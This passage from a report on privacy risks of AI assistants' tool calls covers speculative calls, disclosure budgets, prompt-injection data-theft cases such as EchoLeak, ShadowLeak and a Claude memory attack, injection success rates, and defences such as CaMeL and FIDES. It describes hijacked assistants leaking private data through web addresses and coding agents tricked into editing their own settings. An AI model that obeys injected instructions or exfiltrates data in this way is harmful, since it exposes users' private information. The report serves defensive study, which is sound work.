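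Jeong and colleagues used GPT-4 to score each reconstruction from 0 to 1 on several kinds of similarity to the original question. In the main test, reconstructions scored 0.77 for having the same purpose, 0.74 for needing the same type of source, and 0.52 for concerning the same subject. The researchers describe the first two scores as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in the prompts. That figure is a similarity score, not the share of questions recovered. The observer usually learned what sort of thing the user wanted, but was less reliable about the exact subject. Each test set had only 20 questions.

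The attack relies mainly on which sites the assistant visits. Adding the timing of the visits brought no consistent improvement.

Observing several sessions exposed more about the person. The researchers took profiles of invented people, each with 32 traits, from a published dataset and had an assistant answer three to five questions for each person in each of seven sessions. From all seven sessions, the observer inferred 12 to 14 traits for most people, and at most 19, with a similarity score above 0.7. From three sessions, it usually inferred six to ten. The researchers deliberately wrote some of each person's traits into the questions. Some traits, such as whether someone is a military veteran, are also easy to guess because most people give the same answer.

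This attack assumes that the user has no VPN and no encrypted address lookups. A VPN hides the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN company can then see them. An assistant that browses from its maker's servers also hides the sites from the user's internet provider, but the maker handles the browsing and receives far more than site names. Running an assistant locally protects the user's documents from a model host, but the assistant then browses over the user's own connection.

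### Searching private documents first

In the Lee's Market example, the simplest remedy is to search the company's files before the web. The assistant would have found the growth rate there and sent only the Instagram search, which does not name the company.

Many assistants search private files and the web at the same time to be faster. Gurung and colleagues published a sample plan that looks for a company's training budget in both places in one step. Waiting for the result from the private files makes the assistant slower but avoids an external call whenever the files contain the answer.

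Even with the order changed, the assistant can copy what it has read into later searches, so the deployer also needs to check those searches. No one has yet measured how much leakage changing the order would prevent by itself.

### Disclosure budgets

A disclosure budget limits the total amount an assistant may reveal during one task or to one recipient. The software records what each recipient has received and evaluates each new call together with that record. In the Lee's Market case, it would hold the third search because the same search engine already has the company's name and the question about its growth.

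Measuring how much a list of calls reveals is difficult. Gurung and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 76% of the lists that leaked, and about 63% of the lists it flagged had leaked. Without that training, the same model flagged almost every list. The classifier also has to be given the private facts to protect. A company could write these down for a pending sale, but nobody could do so for everything in a person's inbox.

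Budgets are easier to calculate for numbers, such as a laboratory result or a salary. One way to protect a number is to add random noise before sending it. In *metric differential privacy*, a mechanism *M* that adds the noise must satisfy

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε × d) × Pr[M(x′) = z]

for any two true values x and x′ that lie a distance d apart and any output z. A small ε means that nearby true values produce almost the same outputs, so the recipient can hardly tell them apart.

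The guarantee weakens with every fresh release because the values of ε add up. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two possible true values are one unit apart. One noisy release can change the recipient's odds between them by a factor of at most 1.11. After sixteen separate releases, ε totals 1.6 and the limit rises to almost 5. The recipient can average the noisy copies, which divides its error by the square root of their number.

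Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with medical data in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*. An attacker's estimates of the private values were off by an average of 21.8% after one request and 6.2% after 16. The researchers' remedy is to add noise to each value once and reuse the result in every later call, so that repeated requests for a value reveal nothing new. The assistant also calculates related figures from the noisy values. For example, it calculates body mass index from the noisy height and weight, because adding separate noise to the true index would give the recipient another clue to both.

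The method makes results less accurate. At ε = 0.1, medical scores calculated from the reused values were off by 7.8% on average, compared with 20.3% when fresh noise was added to each value. Even the smaller error could put a patient in the wrong risk group. The method also assumes that the software has correctly identified every private value.

The same principle applies to a release check that replaces exact details with vaguer ones. Suppose a user is travelling on 26 April 2026. If the check changes the date to "late April" in one call and "a Sunday" in another, a recipient of both can work out the exact date, because only one Sunday falls in the last ten days of that month. The check should choose one vaguer version and use it throughout the task.

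*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget for the total detail a model host sees about each of a user's files. Software on the user's computer replaces the files with a simplified description of their types and connections, and a remote model plans the work from that description. In tests on 60 tasks, the complete system reduced the usefulness of the plans by less than 2.2%. This is encouraging for planning, where the model often needs only a file's type, but a web search usually has to contain the words being searched for.

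A budget must apply from the first call. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked private values in systems of several cooperating agents and found that leaks did not build up steadily over long conversations. Of the values that leaked in tool calls, 64% leaked between the first and third turns. The study counted only values that agents disclosed outright, not what an observer could infer by combining harmless calls. Still, it suggests that a budget that allows a few careless calls at the start would miss most direct disclosures.

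### Separating sessions and splitting providers

In a test by Duan and colleagues, linking four tasks raised the observer's success from 26.25% to 32.77%, so keeping a user's sessions apart should prevent that increase. To keep them apart, the assistant must not send a lasting user identifier or carry remembered facts from one session into another. Yu and colleagues also give each file a new random label in every session so that the host cannot recognise it by its label. Separating sessions does not limit what the calls within one task reveal, and it can add calls if the assistant has to repeat a lookup from an earlier session.

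An assistant could split the searches for a single task among different providers so that none receives them all. If one search engine had received the two questions about Lee's Market and another had received the Instagram question, neither could have inferred the growth rate from its own records. The same number of calls would then go to more recipients, each with its own logs and suppliers. Two providers may also pass their queries to the same search engine, as ChatGPT's suppliers appear to do with Google.

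The best available evidence suggests that splitting calls among providers helps only a little against profiling. Duan and colleagues compared what an observer could infer from a whole task with what one server could infer from its share of the calls. Seeing the whole task raised the success rate 9.4 points above guessing, and seeing one server's share raised it 6.3 points. A single provider therefore got about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing, and several providers each got some of it. The assistants used different servers for different jobs, so the result is only indirect evidence about dividing similar searches among providers.

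### Decoys and fewer websites

Decoy traffic hides a real request among false ones. In the defence that Jeong and colleagues tested, a language model invents questions on related subjects, and the assistant researches them at the same time as the real one. For example, it might research how to help a depressed friend while also researching whether yoga or meditation is better for sleep.

One decoy lowered the observer's score for recovering the purpose of a question from 0.77 to 0.61, and five lowered it only to 0.57. Decoys based on a false persona made guesses about a user's work 24% less accurate but had no effect on guesses about their behaviour. Jeong and colleagues report that the defences they tried reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average.

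Decoys add more calls than any other remedy here. If each question reaches about 70 domains, five decoys would send the assistant to about 350 more. These calls are unnecessary by design. They cost money, put load on other people's websites and can leave a false record about the user, much as abandoned speculative calls do. A decoy about an illness could harm the user more than the real question would.

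Visiting fewer sites gave similar protection in the same study. With only a tenth of the domains, about seven per question, the observer's score also fell to 0.61. A language model scored the quality of the assistant's reports at 8.54, compared with 8.55 for the full set. At 2% of the domains, the quality score dropped to 7.65. An assistant cannot know in advance which sites will be useful, but a deployer can cap the number of sites per request and lower the cap until the answers get worse.

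## Calls sent in advance and never used

Speculative calls are calls that software sends before the assistant has chosen them. Like decoys, they add unneeded calls, but their purpose is to save time rather than to protect the user. Speculation is attractive because agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. *SPORK* (2026) measured the wait at 16% to 37% of an agent's running time on three sets of tasks. The share was highest on tasks with a lot of web browsing, where half of the calls finished within 1.19 seconds but the slowest 5% took about 70 seconds or more.

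Systems predict calls in different ways. *Act While Thinking* (Sui, Zhao and colleagues) predicts them from sequences that recur within an application. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lets a voice assistant start calling tools while the user is still speaking. The software discards the result of a wrong prediction, as *ETA* (2026) does whenever the model makes a different call from the predicted one.

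### The lease example

Mohammadi and colleagues describe a tenant who asks, "What's the penalty for breaking my lease early?" The software sends three calls within a quarter of a second.

| Query | Time sent | Recipient | Used in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tenant rights lease termination penalty" | 0.10 s | Search provider | Yes |
| "available apartments near me" | 0.15 s | Search provider | No |
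| "current personal loan rates" | 0.25 s | Loan-rates service | No |

In a longer version, the software runs the search on eviction law, then sends the loan request because it predicts that an evicted tenant may need to borrow money.

The *issued trace*, S, is the record of every call the software sent, which here means all three. The *committed trace*, C, contains only the calls whose results the assistant used, which here means the first. The extra exposure to a recipient i is

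Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C)

where Oᵢ(S) is what the recipient actually saw, Oᵢ(C) is what it would have seen if the assistant had never speculated, and the backslash means "in the first but not in the second". For the search provider, the extra exposure is the apartment search. For the loan-rates service it is the whole request, since without speculation that company would have received nothing.

Sending a call in advance adds very little exposure if the call turns out to be needed, because the recipient would have received the same query a moment later. Only a recipient that records when queries arrive could notice the difference.

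### Why discarding the result does not help

The first of the paper's two propositions is that once software sends a call, it cannot remove what the recipient has recorded, because the record is on the recipient's system. Software can often hold back or reverse a change, for example by refunding a payment, but it cannot make a search provider erase a phrase it has recorded. Any decision to protect the user therefore has to come before the software sends the call.

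The second proposition is that a read-only call, which looks something up without changing anything, still discloses information. Many speculative systems nevertheless treat read-only calls as safe. Hooper and colleagues send read-only calls early and hold calls that change something until the user has finished speaking. They borrowed the idea from computer processors, which delay writing to memory until an instruction is certain to go ahead. The rule prevents accidental payments but allows searches and document lookups, the calls most likely to reveal what the user is thinking about.

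Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, use a similar rule and describe the harm from a wrong guess at a read-only call as wasted work. Their results point to another privacy risk. Their system predicts calls by retrieving similar past ones. When all users shared one store of past calls, 14% to 68% of the predictions for a user came from other people's histories. Sending such a predicted call early could give the recipient details from someone else's request. Keeping a separate store for each user removed this risk and barely changed how often the predictions were right.

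### A check before sending

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a check that resembles the release checks for ordinary calls but also considers whether the assistant has committed to the call and how likely it is to do so. The check has five possible outcomes, which it considers in this order:

1. Block the call if its tool or destination is not on the permitted list.
2. Defer the call if it is speculative and the assistant is unlikely to use it. The default threshold is an estimated probability of 0.7.
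3. Rewrite the call if an argument is too sensitive for the recipient.
4. Use a local substitute, such as a document collection on the deployer's own servers, if the rules require one for an external destination.
5. Defer the call if the task has used up its allowance of sensitive calls. Otherwise, allow it.

If the check lacks the information to decide, it defers or blocks the call. The software checks a deferred call again if the assistant chooses the path that needs it, and otherwise never sends it.

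In the lease example, the check could replace the apartment search with a generic query and answer the loan request from a local source. The prototype keeps the local result even if the assistant later needs the real call, so a poor substitute can spoil the answer. The researchers suggest that a better version would send the real request at that point, when the task justifies the disclosure.

The default threshold would stop most speculative calls. In the researchers' tests, the model that planned the calls estimated an average probability of 0.35 to 0.39 that a speculative call would be used. In a small timing test on nine tasks, a policy that only deferred unlikely calls held back 94% of them.

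### How much an observer learns

The researchers compared twelve policies, including no speculation and unrestricted speculation. In the main test, they wrote 30 tasks on sensitive subjects and fixed in advance which calls each answer needed, so any extra leakage had to come from speculation. Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer, which saw what the outside services would see and tried to pick the sensitive subject from a list of 30. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Each task ran three times.

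| Policy | Subject recovered | Calls reaching providers, per task |
|---|---|---|
| No speculation | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| Unrestricted speculation | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Permitted tools only | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Read-only tools only | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Scrub the record afterwards | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Rewrite sensitive arguments | 0.53 | 3.73 |
| Use a local substitute | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| Drop every sensitive call | 0.44 | 1.03 |

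Without speculation, the observer identified the subject in 40 of 90 runs, because the needed call often revealed the subject by itself. With speculation, it identified the subject in 87. The allow-list and the read-only rule made no difference because the revealing calls were permitted lookups, and scrubbing came too late to help. Rewriting removed most of the extra leakage, and the local substitute removed all of it.

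The other four policies appeared only in tests where a language model planned the calls, which is closer to real use. One removed personal identifiers before sending, one deferred unlikely calls, and two tracked sensitive data from its source and blocked calls containing it. In these tests, the model proposed about eight speculative calls per task and abandoned 82% to 89% of them, but speculation increased the observer's success less than it did in the main test.

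| Test with a language model as planner | No speculation | Unrestricted | Rewrite | Local substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, simulated tools | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 30 tasks on health, work and finance | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 150 tasks, same speculative calls under every policy | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 30 tasks, timing test with DuckDuckGo | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

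In the 150-task test, the difference between speculating and not speculating fell just short of statistical significance. The jump from 0.44 to 0.97 therefore shows what speculation can reveal under controlled conditions, but it is a poor estimate of how much more speculation reveals in an ordinary product. The evidence for the two best remedies, rewriting and local substitutes, is more consistent, because they had the lowest recovery in every test with a planning model.

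Those two policies did better than no speculation, probably because the prototype also reused early results for calls that the answer needed. The provider then received a generic version of the needed search, or nothing. In one run of the 150 tasks, the local-substitute policy scored zero only because the assistant sent no calls to outside providers.

Removing names and numbers before sending barely reduced recovery, from 0.49 to 0.47 in the first of these tests. A query such as "current personal loan rates" contains no identifier to remove. Disguising the destinations did not help either, because the search phrases alone revealed the subject.

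Live searches gave similar results. With DuckDuckGo and Opus as the observer, recovery was 0.49 for unrestricted speculation and 0.04 with rewriting, the same as with simulated tools. With Brave's search engine, recovery fell from 0.67 to 0.44, but that test had only nine tasks, so the difference is two tasks.

### The cost in speed and answer quality

Speculation saved little time in these tests. With a single search tool, the median task took 8.39 seconds without speculation and 7.94 seconds with it, a saving of 5.4%. Rewriting kept most of that saving, with a median of 8.04 seconds, but local substitutes eliminated it, with a median of 8.45 seconds.

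On tasks that used at least three tools at once, unrestricted speculation cut time by 12.3%. Rewriting cut it by 11.3%, local substitutes by 9.6%, and deferring unlikely calls by 12.9%. Deferring gives up little speed because a call that the assistant abandons saves no time. A deployer can therefore send only the most likely calls early and keep most of the time savings.

How many calls go out depends on the threshold. In the 150-task test, a threshold of 0.3 let through 5.4 calls per task and gave a recovery of 0.12, no better than unrestricted speculation. A threshold of 0.9 let through about one call and gave 0.06. (For the default of 0.7, the paper reports 0.047 in one place and 0.080 in another.)

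Voice assistants have more to gain from sending calls early. Hooper and colleagues made cloud models respond 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy. Part of that speedup comes from letting the model reason while the user speaks. This reasoning discloses nothing to tool providers, and its share of the speedup would remain if the tool calls waited until the user finished.

Protecting privacy had no clear effect on the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated between 77% and 83% of tasks successful under each of the twelve policies, and the policy without speculation had the highest rate. With 90 runs per policy, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Under the GDPR, a company would struggle to justify the abandoned searches as necessary if its users could get equally good answers half a second later without them.

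### What the guarantee depends on

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that their check keeps forbidden information out of the extra exposure if three conditions hold:

- Every call passes through the check, and no log, cache or retry queue receives the raw arguments first.
- The labels that mark arguments and destinations as sensitive are correct.
- Rewriting and local substitutes really do remove the forbidden information.

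Logs can easily break the first condition. In one test, a model that saw the software's own log, with each argument cut to a 20-character summary, recovered the subject 24% of the time. With a provider's full view, the same model recovered it 26% of the time. A deployer that sends its logs to an outside monitoring company could therefore disclose nearly as much to that company as to the search engine.

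The prototype does not meet the second condition. The researchers compared its labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 394 calls, and the two agreed on the sensitivity of the arguments only 31% of the time. The prototype labelled all arguments "intent-revealing", the most sensitive category, without reading them. This errs on the side of privacy and may partly explain why rewriting scored well. A more selective labeller would let more calls through unchanged and would sometimes label arguments as less sensitive than they are. When the researchers deliberately marked about a fifth of the sensitive items as public, recovery rose to 0.06 with rewriting and 0.08 with local substitutes, still below the 0.12 for unrestricted speculation.

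The proof also treats the model's host as trusted, although an outside host would see all the guesses before the check could act.

### Which products send calls early

There appears to be no published count of how many assistants make speculative calls, or how often. Product documentation shows that the practice is no longer limited to research, at least in voice assistants.

Deepgram's *Speculative replies & turn confirmation* explains that voice agents built with its software start preparing a reply before confirming that the user has finished speaking. They hold the spoken answer until that confirmation but send tool calls immediately. If a caller says "find me a clinic that treats addiction", pauses, and adds "actually, don't look that up", the agent may already have sent the request. Deepgram warns developers that cancelling a call after it reaches a server discards the response, "but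 your endpoint ran". Whether an outsider learns anything depends on who runs that server and whom it contacts.

Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user's turn is confirmed* describes a setting, added in September 2026, that makes a tool wait for that confirmation. The setting, `defer_until_eot`, is `false` by default, and developers have to set it to `true` for each tool they want to delay. Deepgram recommends it for irreversible actions such as ending a call or charging a card. A developer concerned about privacy would also need to turn it on for searches, which Deepgram expects most developers to send early.

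LiveKit's competing framework also starts the model's reply early by default but holds the speech until the user has finished, according to *Agent speech and audio*. Developers can turn early replies off, and those who keep them should test whether tool calls also wait.

The coding assistant Qwen Code predicts a programmer's next instruction and can start work on it before they submit it. Qwen's *Followup Suggestions* lists this early execution as experimental and off by default. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* adds that early execution can use only certain tools and makes its file changes in a separate layer. Qwen Code can discard unwanted edits in that layer, but it could not take back a web request, so the feature's privacy depends on the tool restrictions.

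## How retrieval lets attackers in and data out

External calls send data out and bring text back, some of which an attacker may have written. Suppose the assistant checking the Orme Textiles contract runs its needless search and opens one of the results. The page could contain a hidden instruction to add the sale price to the next web address the assistant requests. If the assistant obeys, whoever owns that address can read the price in their server logs. If the assistant had read only the contract, it would not have opened the page or sent the request.

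### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to send data out

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that users who combine tools themselves can stay safe only by avoiding this combination. The table shows which of the conditions common actions meet.

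| What the assistant does | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the user's files or saved memories | Yes | If someone else wrote part of them | No |
| Reads the user's email | Yes | Yes, because anyone can send an email | No |
| Searches the web | No | Yes, in titles and extracts | Yes, but the phrase goes to the search provider, not straight to the attacker |
| Opens a web page | No | Yes | Yes, because the page's owner sees the address requested |
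| Sends an email or submits a form | No | Sometimes, in the reply | Yes |
| Shows a link or image in its answer | No | No | Yes, when the user's browser requests it |
| Runs a calculation on the deployer's own servers | No | No | No |

Opening a web page meets two of the conditions, so an attacker can steal data if the model's context also contains something private. This could be the founder's contract, or facts from earlier chats if the assistant has memory.

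The conditions can come from different tools, so a deployer has to assess an assistant's tools together, even though a calendar reader and a page fetcher may each look harmless. Willison blames MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. He also describes a single MCP server that met all three conditions, GitHub's, which could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

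Uploaded documents can also be untrusted. If Brandt's lawyers drafted the contract, its text came from the other side of the deal. The assistant could still check it fairly safely if it had no way to send anything out, including through links in its answer.

### Three documented cases

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider's email make Copilot leak the user's private data. Willison (2025) explains that attacks of this kind make the assistant look up private data and put it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents among the data at risk. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it without customers having to act. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability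 Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

The security company Radware found a similar combination in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that browses the web and writes reports. Users could also connect it to their Gmail accounts. According to *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025), one crafted email could make the agent send inbox data to an attacker while the user saw nothing unusual. The data left from OpenAI's servers, and Radware (2025) says the theft produced no visible sign on the victim's network or devices. A company that monitored only its own outgoing traffic would therefore have missed it. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

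The most recent of the three cases involved Claude's memory. Every day, Claude summarises its user's recent chats and adds the summary to each new conversation. It can also search older chats. In July 2026, *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that a hostile website could use Claude's page-fetching tool to obtain Paul's name, employer and home town from these memories.

Anthropic had anticipated this kind of theft and let the tool open only addresses that appeared in the user's message, in search results or on a page that Claude had already fetched. Attackers could still extract data through links on fetched pages, because they control the links on their own sites. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and that it has since stopped the tool from following those links.

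All three cases are researchers' demonstrations, not known thefts. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), for example, describes ShadowLeak as a flaw that could have led to harm. The lack of known victims is only weakly reassuring, because a theft that leaves no trace on the victim's side is hard to discover.

The weakness is common. Willison's 2025 article links to reports of similar flaws in more than a dozen products since April 2023. He says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data left. But in August 2025, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a flaw a day in products that included ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's coding agent Jules, fixes were less reliable. Willison (2025) notes in *The Summer of Johann* that in "an alarming number of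 cases" the vendor had not fixed the problem within the 90 or 120 days that Rehberger allowed.

### How the risk grows with each fetch

A simple model shows why the number of fetches matters. Let *p* be the probability that a fetched page contains an attack, and *q* the probability that the attack succeeds once the assistant reads the page. A single fetch is then safe with probability 1 − pq. If the fetches are independent, all *n* of them are safe with probability (1 − pq)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one successful attack is

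risk = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

The values of *p* below are made up. A *q* of 3% is close to the rates OpenAI reported in 2026 for attacks hidden in retrieved content, while 20% represents a weaker assistant or a more skilful attacker.

| p | q | Risk with 5 fetches | Risk with 50 fetches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly n × p × q, so ten times as many fetches means about ten times the risk. Even the small per-user risks in the first row would give a service that handles a million such requests about 150 successful attacks with five fetches per request and about 1,500 with fifty. Fifty is realistic for research assistants, since those that Jeong and colleagues studied visited even more sites.

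#### Where independence fails

Hostile pages probably cluster on the web. An attacker who wants medical data will write pages about illnesses, and several results for one search may come from the same attacker. If hostile pages do cluster, the formula overstates the share of all requests that retrieve one, but an average *p* understates the danger for users who ask about the targeted subject.

Repeated attempts against the same model also tend to succeed or fail together. VentureBeat quotes a February 2026 system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model, on attacks against a model operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts and 99% after 24. It rose more slowly, probably because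 some attacks worked easily and others failed however often they were repeated.

Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. A hostile page can recommend the page the assistant opens next, so the choice of page after a bad fetch is no longer random. Attackers can also revise an attack that fails. And because many people use the same model, a page that works against one user will probably work against others, so thefts would cluster.

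The formula gives the probability that an attack takes control of the assistant, not that data leaks. If the context contains nothing private or the assistant has no way to send data out, an attack may still corrupt the answer but cannot steal private data.

### Injection success rates in 2026

AI companies now publish estimates of *q*, and the rates have fallen. The main figures from 2026 measure different things.

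TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's August results for three versions of GPT-5.6. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages, files or tool results, succeeded around 3% to 4% of the time. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for a newer model. The Decoder reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, including a test by the security company Gray Swan.

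| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, by attempt | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

A deployer cannot rank the two companies' models from this table, because the attacks and the ways of counting attempts differ. The percentages also don't give the probability of a breach in use, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's. They apply only once an attack has reached the model, so they estimate *q* but not *p*.

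Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test the company reports, but had one weakness that was less pronounced in earlier models. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this weakness as injections in text that users paste in themselves. The founder is exposed to it if they paste in clauses that Brandt's lawyers wrote. Deployers therefore cannot treat everything in a user's message as the user's own words.

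An attack success rate of zero shows only that the tested attacks failed. Attackers do not choose attacks at random, but even if the 129 browser scenarios were an independent random sample of the attacks in circulation, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an attack on Auto Mode in Claude Code, a setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test the setting, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Rehberger then designed an attack for this product that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. The user asked only for a summary of a web page, but the site was built so that the agent's own efforts to read the page led it to run the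 attacker's code. The site contained no harmful instruction, so a filter that searches pages for suspicious instructions would not have detected the attack.

A test is not more informative just because it includes more attacks, either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated in many forms. Blocking all of them is little evidence that an assistant would block a different kind of attack.

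Independent reviews are less favourable than the companies' averages. PromptArmor, a security company that sells assessments of AI products, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it covers, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports that in a review of 100 agents already in use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document. That figure is a share of agents, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's rates, which are shares of attempts. It also covers whole products, including the tools and permissions their makers gave them.

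### Cutting off outgoing calls

Any filter or model will sometimes miss an attack, so the more dependable defences limit what a hijacked assistant can do. Willison is sceptical of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying until one gets through. He favours the rule, from a paper on secure design, that once an agent has read untrusted text, software should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

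Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Software that blocked sensitive calls as soon as untrusted text entered the context reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. But in tests without attacks, it also reduced the average share of tasks completed across the four areas from 84% to 42%.

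The drop in task completion depended on the type of task. On Slack tasks, completion fell from 93% to 20% because the agent had to read other people's messages before it could act. Completion did not fall on travel tasks, because the researchers' policy let the agent use many travel tools after reading untrusted text, as long as no confidential data went to the wrong party.

A strict cut-off works when the assistant only has to read one page and summarise it, but not for web research, because the assistant would have to stop after the first page. For research, the assistant could do all its web reading before opening any private files, then be blocked from making further external calls, so that it never has both private data and a way to send it out.

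That order conflicts with the advice to search private files before the web. The deployer can avoid the conflict by using two separate contexts. One model reads the private files, works out which public fact is missing, and writes a question asking for it. Another, which has never seen the files, receives only that question and searches for the answer. The question still needs a release check, since the first model could include a secret in it.

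### Restricting which addresses an assistant may open

Limiting which web addresses an assistant can open makes it harder to send data to an attacker while still letting the assistant read the web. Under Anthropic's rule for Claude, for example, the software opens only addresses supplied by the user or a search. If an attacker tells the model to add a secret to a web address, the resulting address came from neither source, so the software will not open it, even if the model does not detect the attack.

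After the July 2026 fix, Claude can no longer follow a link from a page it has fetched unless the address also comes from the user or a search. This is less convenient and may lead to an extra search, which sends another phrase to the search provider. The deployer therefore accepts slightly more routine disclosure in return for protection against data theft.

Some companies instead keep a list of permitted sites, which fails if it is too broad. Willison's summary of Rehberger's findings includes a ChatGPT list of permitted image sources that covered a Microsoft cloud storage domain, where any customer can rent space and read the access logs. An attacker could therefore collect data there. Claude Code allowed, without approval, a few network commands that seemed only to look up addresses, but the lookups could carry data to an attacker's server.

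A safer list names individual hosts and leaves out services where anyone can set up pages. It also has to cover every kind of request, including images, links in answers and address lookups, not just those made through the tool labelled "web". The assistant must not be able to edit the list. Several of Rehberger's attacks got a coding agent to change its own settings and give itself more dangerous tools.

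Even a good list of permitted destinations cannot control what data is sent to them. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an injected instruction can make an agent that is allowed to send email include sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Preventing this requires software that tracks where the message's contents came from.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, checks where the data in each tool call came from. The model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and separate software carries out the plan and enforces the rules. Because CaMeL does not alter the model, companies can use it with models they rent. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where a plan will send information.

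Costa and colleagues built a related system at Microsoft called FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. For instance, the sender and recipients of an email may read it. When the assistant combines data, the restrictions on each piece apply to the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

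Before each call, the software can apply two rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends data may go ahead only if

R ⊆ S

where R is everyone who can see what the call sends, S is everyone allowed to read the data, and ⊆ means that everyone in R is also in S.

Applied strictly, these rules would stop an assistant from doing much after reading one email from a stranger. FIDES reduces this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three recent emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar.

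1. The software fetches the emails, stores them and gives the planning model only a name for the stored text.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers whether they contain a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no".
3. The planning model sees the answer. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but cannot fit an instruction into one word that the software has fixed in advance.
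4. If the answer is "yes", the second model extracts the date, time and participants, and the software passes them to the calendar without showing them to the planning model.

The reader rule could also prevent leaks that involve no attacker. If only the founder may read the Orme Textiles contract, any search phrase the model writes after reading it carries the same restriction. A search provider is not a permitted reader, so the software would block the query "Orme Textiles Brandt Holdings acquisition agreement". It would also block the harmless query "Brandt Holdings" unless the founder approved it, because the rule depends on a phrase's source, not its meaning.

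#### What tracking costs

The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when no one was attacking it.

| Tasks | No rules | Simple cut-off | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the simple cut-off, but far fewer than an agent with no rules. On travel tasks, it did worse than both because GPT-4o had trouble working with stored text it could not see. Replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel result from 41% to 68%. Both models date from 2024, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks because of confusion.

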